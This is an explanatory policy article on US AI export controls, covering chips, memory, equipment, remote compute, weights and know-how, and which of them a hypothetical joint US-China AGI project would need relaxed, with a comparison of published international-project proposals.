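# Which AI export controls a joint AGI project with China would have to relax

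## The controlled technologies and how US export licensing works

Export controls are legal limits on what people and companies may send abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the technology behind advanced artificial intelligence, and several of its allies restrict parts of the same supply chain. A hypothetical joint project with Chinese members to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would run into these rules. How many of them governments would have to relax depends on where the project would do its computing, who would own it and what its members could take home.

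The relevant restrictions cover chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory, advanced AI chips, remote access to computing power, model weights and technical data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules for civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

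BIS has given much the same reason for the controls since the first of them. It wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that advanced chips could help China modernise its military, design and test weapons, and run mass surveillance. It also objected to China's aim of an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which is why it restricts chipmaking machines as well as chips. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the United States and its allies militarily. A civilian purpose alone would therefore not exempt a joint AGI project from the stated concern. By January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS also cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority",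 an aim even harder to reconcile with a shared project.

### From the factory to the model

Chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. In a chip factory, or fab, machines repeatedly lay films of material on each wafer, print circuit patterns on it with light and etch the patterns in, until the wafer holds dozens of processor dies, the small rectangles of circuitry that do the arithmetic. These machines are the layer called chipmaking equipment, and BIS is mainly concerned with those that fabs need for "advanced-node" chips, which have the finest circuitry. Few AI companies own a fab. A designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and a separate firm may do the packaging and testing. BIS gave both kinds of firm extra procedures for checking whether an order is lawful in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for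 Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data quickly so that the processor spends less time waiting for it. Memory makers stack memory dies on top of one another, and a packaging firm mounts the stacks beside the processor die, where very wide connections link the two. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip that comes up often in the licensing rules, has 141 gigabytes of this memory and can read or write 4.8 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia. BIS controls the memory stacks separately because a company that could make excellent processor dies but could not get the memory would still have no competitive AI chip.

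Chips then go into servers, and servers into data centres. Nvidia's partners build H200 servers with four or eight chips that each draw up to 700 watts, and a large training site links many thousands of chips to work on one model. The site's users may be in the building or on another continent. Those on another continent have remote access to computing power, which means they rent time on the chips and no hardware crosses a border for them. BIS (2026) said in a press release that its November 2026 rule on remote access aims to keep the practice from becoming a way round the existing restrictions.

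During training, the chips process enormous amounts of text and other data while a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help. Unlike a chip factory, weights can be copied at almost no cost.

Each of these steps involves know-how. Fabs have process recipes, memory makers have methods for bonding stacks, chip designers have layouts, and AI laboratories know how to keep long training runs from failing. The EAR's term for controlled information of this kind is "technology", which can be transferred in a document or in a conversation between engineers.

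The layers are separable because each downstream layer gives a country some of the benefit of the layers above it, without the ability to reproduce them. A country that cannot buy chipmaking machines may still buy chips. If it cannot buy chips, it may rent time on them, and if it cannot rent time, it may still receive a finished model.

### Control numbers

BIS identifies each controlled item by an Export Control Classification Number, or control number. The first digit gives the broad category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers, and the letter after it gives the type of item: A for finished goods, B for production equipment, D for software and E for technology. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The machines that make advanced chips are mainly classified under 3B001 and 3B002.

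Two of the six layers fit this scheme badly. Remote access has no number because a service over a network is not an item on the list, so BIS controls it by regulating the export of the chips that go into the data centre. Model weights had the number 4E091. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS created it in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule behind it, and formally removed the number in November 2026.

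| Layer | Place in the chain | Main US control |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Machines that turn wafers into dies | 3B001 and 3B002 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory stacks beside the processor | 3A090.c |
| Advanced AI chips | Finished chips, and computers that contain them | 3A090.a and 3A090.b; 4A090 |
| Remote access to computing power | Use of a data centre over a network | No number; a licence requirement on the chips, depending on who uses the data centre |
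| Model weights | The product of training | 4E091 until November 2026; no specific number since |
| Technical data | Know-how at every step | 3E001 and 4E001 for know-how about the chips, machines and computers |

The 2023 text of 3E001, one of the entries for technical data, covers technology for developing or producing listed chips, materials and manufacturing equipment. This includes knowledge of how to make an H200, but not of how to train a model on H200s.

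### Total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS needed a yardstick that works for chips of very different designs. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defined in 2023 as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of the computation in training or running a neural network. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their datasheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. If a chip contains several processing units, its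 score is the sum of theirs.

Reading the H200's score off a datasheet takes some care. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the version of the chip with the highest speed. AceCloud's *Nvidia H200 GPU Datasheet* (2026), a cloud provider's copy of the specification, carries the footnote that explains the number: it is a speed "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the speed on dense data, where there is nothing to skip. That is half the listed figure, about 989 trillion operations a second. Since this already counts multiplications and additions separately, it stands for 2 × MacTOPS, and the sum is

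989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The 8-bit figures give the same score, because the H200 is twice as fast on numbers half as long. At 64 bits the chip performs only 67 trillion operations a second, for a score of about 4,300, but BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest score.

Under the 2023 text, a data-centre chip falls into the stricter category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a lower TPP can fall into the same category if it is dense enough. BIS calculates "performance density" by dividing TPP by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into 3A090.a if its performance density is at least 5.92, which means a die of about 270 square millimetres or less. Somewhat weaker or less dense chips go into a second category, 3A090.b.

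TPP measures peak arithmetic speed but not how quickly data reaches the processor, which can matter a good deal. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the older H100, and so the same TPP, but its memory is larger and 1.4 times as fast. In Nvidia's preliminary measurements, the H200 ran one mid-sized language model 1.9 times as fast as the H100. To account for memory speed, BIS added a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth in January 2026, when it set a TPP ceiling of 21,000 for the chips it would consider letting into China.

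### Goods made outside the United States

Manufacturers outside the United States make many of the chips at issue, so a law that covered only shipments from the United States would miss them. BIS's foreign direct product rules bring some foreign-made goods under the EAR because of the American technology behind them. *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, published by BIS, describes two ways a foreign-made item can qualify. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as a chip designed with controlled American design tools. Or it may come from a factory in which an essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology or software, even if that equipment came from a third country. Testing machines count as essential equipment.

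BIS limits that reach by tying each rule to particular products and to particular destinations or buyers. The advanced computing rule covers AI chips and the computers that contain them. It applies when the seller knows that the goods are going to certain countries, or to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rewrote neighbouring rules in November 2026. Since December 2024, BIS has also had foreign direct product rules for some chipmaking equipment.

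Under this rule, a joint project could not avoid American law by buying chips from an Asian foundry or building its data centre in a neutral country if an essential machine in the foundry was derived from American technology. The rule would not cover a supply chain free of that technology, but that would be close to the independent chip industry BIS says it wants to prevent.

### When an exporter needs a licence

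Whether an item subject to the EAR needs an export licence depends on both the item and its destination. For example, 3A090 chips need a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, though BIS exempts a number of close partners in D:1 and D:4.

Ownership can trigger the same requirement. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that since November 2023 they have needed a license to supply these items to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in D:5 or Macau, wherever the company itself is located. A Chinese firm's European subsidiary therefore counts as a Chinese buyer for this purpose, and the ownership of a joint project would matter as much as its location.

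Other controls, called end-use controls, depend on what the buyer will do with an item, and can apply even if the item would not otherwise need a licence. They usually apply when the exporter knows the item will serve a listed purpose, such as producing advanced-node chips in China. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access takes this form. End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. The best known is BIS's Entity List, which names companies and organisations that raise specific national security or foreign policy concerns. Exporters need a licence to ship specified items to them.

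The controls also apply to people. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for "U.S. persons" whose activities support the development or production of certain chips in China. An American engineer could need a licence for that work even without shipping anything.

A licence exception lets anyone who meets its conditions make certain transactions that would otherwise need a licence. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, lets exporters send certain chips to China after notifying BIS. In the 2023 text, it covered powerful chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b. The H200, a data-centre chip well above the 4,800 threshold, does not qualify. A companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, needs no notice. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*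 (2024) defined it as covering exports to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, except Macau and the D:5 countries, and transfers between parties within Macau or a D:5 country.

Everyone else has to apply for a licence, and BIS and other agencies judge each application under one of several licence review policies. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect to get the licence. BIS adopted that policy in 2023 for advanced chips going to destinations outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. Under case-by-case review, the agencies weigh each application on its facts, as they have done since January 2026 for shipments of H200-class chips from the United States to users in China. Under a presumption of denial, they normally refuse but can still approve an application.

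The default review policy affects whether companies apply for a licence. When BIS moved the H200 class from presumed denial to case-by-case review, the chips still needed a licence. But BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because it thought companies were more likely to apply when denial was not presumed.

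## What a joint project would need, and what relaxing a control can mean

A government could allow a joint project without abolishing its export controls. It could repeal a rule, keep the rule but judge licence applications more leniently, or license only the project. These options differ mainly in how much technology would reach people outside the project.

### Three ways to relax a control

Repeal is the broadest option. BIS could delete a control number, or raise a threshold so that a particular chip falls below it. If it took the H200 out of 3A090, the project's Chinese members could buy the chip without a licence, and so could any other Chinese company not covered by an end-use or end-user control. Repeal would also affect past sales, because under BIS licensing rules, foreign buyers no longer have to meet the conditions of an old licence once exporters can ship the item without one.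 A Chinese data centre that had promised to limit who used its H200s could drop that promise, although the chips would remain subject to the EAR.

BIS can instead leave the rule in place and change the licence review policy, as it did for H200-class chips in January 2026. It made that change without prior notice or public comment and could reverse it the same way.

A new review policy applies only to certain goods and destinations, so it may not cover a joint project. The January policy covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies everywhere else. BIS would therefore review an H200 bound for a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai case by case, but would presume denial if the same chip were bound for that company's data centre in Singapore. A project that put its computers outside China to reassure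 Washington could face the stricter policy if a Chinese company owned them. BIS wrote the rule for companies with a single ultimate parent, and it is unclear how the agency would treat a body that several governments own together.

The narrowest option is a project licence, which would cover only the joint project and leave the general rule in place for everyone else. BIS has no licence type with that name, but its ordinary licences already work much like this. A licence covers the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described. BIS also caps the quantity and value of goods, but not of software or technology. For example, an exporter could apply to send 20,000 H200s to one named data centre to train the project's models, and the licence would not cover any other company or purpose. If a new Chinese laboratory joined later, the exporter would have to apply for a replacement licence.

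Licences normally last four years, but BIS generally allows longer when a transaction is part of a multi-year project. A licence to release technology to an organisation also covers that organisation's permanent and regular foreign employees at the licensed site, unless a BIS condition excludes people from particular countries. This would suit a project that hired Chinese engineers directly, but the licence might not cover researchers on loan from a Chinese university.

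Approval would depend more on politics than on procedure. Agencies that disagree about an application can take the dispute through three interagency bodies and then to the President, so one department's objection need not stop a project that the President has endorsed. The greater weakness of a project licence is that BIS can revoke all or part of it without notice. Because China would be committing money and scientists to the project, it might reasonably ask for a firmer guarantee, such as a treaty that limits revocation, even if a licence were enough to permit the work.

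Some cooperation would not require relaxing any export control. A Chinese laboratory needs no American permission to train a model on Chinese-made chips and publish its findings. BIS also no longer applies a specific control to model weights, although general controls on particular buyers can still matter. A government might advertise such cooperation as a concession without having changed any export rule.

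### When a project actually needs a control relaxed

A project technically requires relaxing a control if it cannot do its stated work while the control applies in full, meaning that BIS refuses every licence the rule calls for.

A control would have to be relaxed if the project's plan includes something the control covers, such as shipping H200s to China, and the project has no workable substitute. Possible substitutes include using Chinese-made chips, putting the data centre in another country, or giving the controlled task to an engineer from a country that needs no licence. A substitute has to work at the project's scale, so chips that are good enough for small experiments do not count if the project cannot get enough of them to train its main model.

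If a substitute exists, relaxing the control is convenient but not necessary. Suppose the project does its computing in Canada and its Chinese scientists work there. They might also like a cluster of advanced chips in Beijing, which would save them time when they want to try out ideas at home, but the project could do its work without it.

Governments may also demand things the project does not need. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It proposes putting all of the project's computing power outside China but letting every member country, including China if it joined, buy frontier chips. Chips in China would be a reward for joining, since they would add nothing to the project's own training runs.

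Such a demand can matter as much as a technical need, because there is no joint project if China refuses to join. Engineers can estimate whether a training run is possible without a given chip, while only negotiations can show whether China would sign without it. Governments can also trade a demand for something else, such as money, votes or access to the finished model, but they cannot negotiate away a technical requirement without changing the project.

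The test depends heavily on how the members define the project's work. If a treaty commits them to building chip factories together, chipmaking equipment is technically required by definition, but if it commits them only to comparing safety tests, almost nothing is. Negotiators would therefore settle much of the export control question when they chose the project's design, possibly before BIS was involved.

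### Four project designs

Four designs cover most of the range. They differ in what Chinese members would have to be able to do.

| Chinese members would have to | Exchange design | Outside-China design | Sites-in-China design | Pooled-industry design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the project's computing power | No, each side uses its own | Yes, on site or remotely | Yes | Yes |
| Hold advanced chips | No more than they can already get | No | Yes, at the project's Chinese sites | Yes |
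| Hold model weights | Only if the agreed exchange includes them | No | At least while the Chinese sites use them | At least while Chinese sites use them |
| Learn the project's methods | Only the agreed results | Yes, for their own part of the work | Yes, including how to run the data centres | Yes, including how to make chips |
| Make advanced chips | No | No | No | Yes |

In the exchange design, each side trains models on its own computers and shares agreed results, such as a method for testing whether a model deceives its users. No hardware has to cross a border. Which controls matter depends on what the members agree to share, and they could choose to share only things that aren't controlled. But this is barely a joint project, since there is no common model and neither side can be sure what the other is holding back.

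In the outside-China design, a single project has one set of models, and all its computers are outside China. Chinese members either travel to the site or log in from home. Logging in from home raises the export-control question of remote access to computing power, while working on site mostly raises the question of what foreign colleagues may learn. Neither arrangement requires Chinese members to own a chip or take home a copy of the weights.

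The sites-in-China design adds data centres in China to those in other member countries. The Chinese sites would need either imported advanced chips or Chinese-made ones. The project could keep legal ownership of the imported chips, but it would still need a licence, because the requirement applies to the destination as well as the owner. Model weights would also have to be in China while the chips there were processing them, though not necessarily in a form that Chinese members could copy.

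In the pooled-industry design, the members also share chip manufacturing. What Chinese companies would need depends on which step they take on. If they only joined finished dies to memory stacks, they would need the memory and the packaging know-how. If they made the dies, they would need the machines and process recipes for advanced chips, the capability BIS most wants to keep from them.

### What the published proposals say

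The published proposals fit these designs only roughly, because their authors were mostly thinking about safety and political control.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. A treaty would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else, and they suggest a limit of 10^24 operations. They want the facility in a neutral place and give Singapore as an example, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China. Those two countries could champion the project, and every other country could join.

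This is the outside-China design, but Chinese membership would not guarantee that Chinese scientists could work at the facility. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the ban but would limit who takes part in the most advanced research. They would vet findings before sharing them with other researchers, including those from countries that had signed the treaty. Chinese members might therefore learn fewer of the methods than the design would allow.

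The proposal is less settled on remote work. Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate the facility's sensitive systems from outside networks, so researchers could not log in to them from Beijing. But they also write that researchers need not all move to one site, and they consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. In some versions, the consortium would run a "compute bank" that outside users could reach remotely. The laboratory network could bring the project closer to the sites-in-China design, and the compute bank could make it depend on remote access.

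Hausenloy and colleagues propose that member states restrict exports of AI chips, their design blueprints and the equipment for making them, but only to countries that have not signed or have broken the rules. By that logic, the restrictions would not apply to China if it signed and complied, even for chipmaking equipment. The paper does not discuss what would happen to existing US controls on China, so it would be a stretch to read it as a case for lifting them.

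Forethought bases its proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invite China to join later as an ordinary member, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, so none would be in China.

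China's influence would also be limited. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be set aside for countries that follow the rules, and the remaining investors would compete for the last 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to equity. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Even if China bought the whole 23 per cent, it could not block such a decision on its own.

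Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. This is a political concession with no engineering purpose. In the footnotes to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei" and might get its equity at a reduced rate in return for providing chip factories. The author also says there that they have become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

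Forethought treats access to chips as the main incentive to join. Member countries could buy chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 or better, while countries that trained very large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. The limit for national projects would be 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. A Chinese member could therefore run a large programme of its own on the chips it bought, which makes this reward a larger concession for the United States. Forethought also hopes that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC would expand production, and that their governments would not supply countries that broke the rules. It does not say whether a Chinese member could buy chipmaking machines.

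The AGI proposal would share less know-how than Intelsat did. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) records that early Intelsat members got free access to all inventions and technical data in return for their investment. The AGI proposal lists profits, influence and chips as benefits, but no technical data, and the project would own the intellectual property. Intelsat is also a poor precedent for including a rival power, because the Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

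Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have the opposite goal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and they want to halt progress towards it. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and puts nearly all AI chips under inspection. They mention a joint project only at the end, listing a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution" among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, and do not say where it would do its computing or who would belong to it.

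China's position would nevertheless be much stronger than in Forethought's plan. The United States and China would be the first two members of the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so each would have a veto.

Their draft is also the most specific of the four on trade. Sales of AI chips between treaty members would have a presumption of approval, with inspectors tracking each chip. Sales of AI chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial for both. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. Since China and the United States would both have a veto, Washington could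 keep refusing to sell China the machines while approving sales of chips.

Know-how would stay tightly restricted even among members. The draft limits research into better AI chips, better ways of making them and more efficient training of general-purpose models, and it forbids members to teach or share anything the treaty body classes as banned. Members could access models that others had trained only if the owner agreed. Scher and colleagues wrote these terms for the halt, when nobody may build AGI. They do not say which terms would still apply once a joint project began, and a project whose members could not discuss training methods would make little progress.

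Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a halt of this kind might end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training computation, and compares seven types of condition for raising it, including the creation of a global AI project. Finke rates that condition high on how easily members could verify it, but low on precedent and respect for national sovereignty. Finke's final recommendation, which does not depend on that condition, is to give a new organisation five years to work out when development could safely resume.

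Finke also points out that if a halt could end only once a particular country had joined the global project, that country would gain considerable influence over whether the halt continued. China could use such a position to refuse to join until it received chips or machines that the project did not need. Finke does not make that connection, name sites for the project, or discuss export controls in the main text.

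None of the four proposals describes an exchange or a pooled chip industry, and none has a separate trade rule for high-bandwidth memory. The proposal by Scher and colleagues comes closest to such a rule, since its inspectors would monitor the factories that make the memory.

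## Remote access to computing power

In the outside-China design, Chinese members only need to use computers outside China, so no chip, machine or file has to enter the country. US export controls hardly restricted such use until November 2026, but a new BIS rule now does. How far the rule would affect a joint project depends mostly on who owns the project and who employs its Chinese scientists.

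### Why rented chips were outside the controls

BIS long treated an export as something that physically leaves the country, or as software that a foreign customer can download. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. On this reasoning, nobody exports chips to a company that sends a training job to a distant data centre and gets back a result, because the company never receives the chips. BIS similarly concluded that a foreign user could run a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

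After BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, this distinction became valuable to Chinese companies. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an early case reported by the Financial Times. The Chinese company iFlytek could no longer buy Nvidia's A100 chips, but it could still rent them through third parties. For a company that wants to train a model, a long lease is nearly as good as owning the chips.

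Megaspeed International used the same gap on a much larger scale. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), it built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, then sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies trying to catch up in AI.

The total amount of rented capacity is uncertain. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports of 670,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. IAPS calculates that this would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 per cent, which implies roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents from every other source. Even if the true figure is half that reported, renting abroad was one of China's main sources of advanced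 computing power.

BIS already had a rule about Chinese-owned companies abroad, but it concerned who bought the chips. In January 2025 BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide requirement, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce the new parts of that requirement. By 2026 exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that it did.

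Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), another law firm's note, concludes that exporters have to find out who owns a customer, because an address in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates is not enough. Beijing criticised the guidance, but the lawyers cited in Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction.

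Under the guidance, a data-centre company with no Chinese parent could still buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers. BIS also told bona fide operators that, until further notice, they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, before the agency had considered public comments. The deadline for comments is 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also formally removed the control on model weights and tightened the checks that chip foundries must make.

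BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule, TechSpot reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce held up action on Megaspeed for months. A joint project seeking a licence would therefore probably have to satisfy the Treasury and the White House as well as BIS.

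In the rule, BIS added an end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR, on the chips inside the data centre, but did not make renting out computers an export. Wiley Rein reads this as materially narrowing the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

Anyone who exports advanced chips, reexports them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to or for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies whether the data centre provides the computing power directly or indirectly, and also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. BIS also requires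 data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

An ordinary server dealer might not know who will rent time on its machines, but suppliers to a joint AGI project could hardly claim the same, because the governments would have announced the project's Chinese partners.

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, other products that contain such chips, and the associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory on its own. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American content (the *de minimis* rule), but that exemption does not apply here. A European server maker that puts American chips into its own machines is therefore still subject to the control.

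Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS adds together data centres that are "linked", meaning networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under that figure simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The sites of a project that trained one model across several countries would closely fit that description. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with many sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

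**Changes of use after export.** A data centre that lawfully bought its chips when it had no Chinese customers needs a licence if it later takes some on. The duty falls on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer, even if they had no part in the original sale. Under Forethought's plan, China would join only after the founders had set up the project. The founders could fill their data centres without applying under section 744.24, then have to apply before the first Chinese institution logged in.

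BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same threat. This exemption would not help an AGI project. A 30-day grace period also covers some shipments already in transit.

**Existing services.** Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they would find it hard to buy more American chips. BIS also made assertions about the legality of earlier deployments of this kind, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions significant but contestable. According to Wiley Rein, the controls did not previously bar such services.

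BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. Hausenloy and colleagues give Singapore as an example location for the MAGIC consortium. If it were built there, it would need a licence for its chips even with no Chinese members, unless it qualified for the exemption for US companies. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system or Entity List designations for the foreign companies involved.

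BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case. This is more lenient than its presumption of denial when a Chinese-owned company tries to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Singapore. But BIS issued the rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, and a joint AGI project would be asking to let its Chinese members help train such models on those chips. A licensing officer is unlikely to approve that without instructions from senior officials.

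### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold sounds enormous, but a small part of one data centre exceeds it. An H200 scores about 15,800 TPP, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is 95 servers of eight chips each, and the chips alone draw about half a megawatt. Around 330 B200s, one of the standard chips in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, are enough to reach the limit. Each performs about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 36,000.

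For comparison, the AI company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, and leading developers have since built larger ones. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200.

| Chip | TPP | Chips that reach the threshold | A 100,000-chip cluster, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | about 130 |
| Blackwell B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 | about 300 |

The time a training run would take just below the threshold is another measure of how strict it is. On any chip, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^24 operations, the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for national programmes, would take about 15 days, and a run of 10^27 operations, Forethought's limit, would take 42 years. Real runs are slower because chips rarely sustain their peak speed. A Chinese company can therefore still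 rent enough computing power to train a modest model or test ideas, but not to train anything close to a frontier system.

It also could not easily build a frontier-sized cluster from small rentals. The 670,000 H100-equivalents in the reports that IAPS cites would take about 880 separate blocks of the permitted size, and the data centres could not be linked. Training a single large model depends on fast connections between the chips, which the linking test covers.

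It is unclear whether the Chinese members' share of a joint project's work counts as access by a Chinese company. If it does, the threshold is low enough that any serious share will exceed it.

### Whether a joint body counts as Chinese

BIS looks at where an organisation and its "ultimate parent company" have their headquarters. The May 2026 guidance defines neither term and does not mention bodies that governments create by treaty.

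The headquarters half of the test should be fairly easy to meet. A treaty normally names the organisation's seat, and a body with its seat and senior management in Geneva is not headquartered in China just because China is a member. Twin headquarters in, for example, Washington and Beijing would be an attractive diplomatic compromise but would give BIS an obvious reason to treat the project as Chinese.

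Ownership is harder. In ordinary company law, an ultimate parent is a company that controls the others in its chain and has no controlling owner itself. Under Forethought's plan, China could buy at most 23 per cent of the equity, so it would not be the parent on any normal reading. A Chinese state-owned company that held 60 per cent would plainly be the parent.

Between those cases the answer is unclear. If the United States and China split ownership evenly, the body may have no ultimate parent. Control can also come from rights other than shares, such as the power to appoint the director. The veto China would have on the Executive Council proposed by Scher and colleagues is weaker evidence of control, because it would let China block decisions but not direct the project alone. Still, BIS expects exporters to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in D:5 countries,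 so a careful supplier would probably ask BIS before shipping.

If the Chinese state held a majority directly, rather than through a state-owned company, a lawyer could argue that the body had no parent company in China, because a government is not a company. BIS would be unlikely to accept this, since any Chinese ministry could use the same argument to buy chips abroad.

A related BIS rule, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and certain other lists to businesses that they own by 50 per cent or more. BIS suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule applies only to owners on those lists and would not decide whether a joint body is Chinese for the purposes of remote access. If it returns, though,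 a project half-owned by a listed company could become subject to that company's restrictions. Many of the Chinese organisations with the most relevant experience might be listed, so the founders would have reason to give the stake to the Chinese government or to an unlisted company created to hold it.

Ownership also determines how BIS would treat the project's own chips. If the joint body has a Chinese ultimate parent, every advanced chip sent to it outside the United States needs a licence under the older ownership rule, and BIS would presume denial. If it does not, only Chinese access to the chips could require a licence, which BIS would review case by case. The founders could make the second outcome much more likely by choosing a seat outside China and keeping any Chinese stake well below half. They could also ask BIS for an advisory opinion before signing. China might object to such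 a minority role, and no export rule can resolve that dispute over power in the project.

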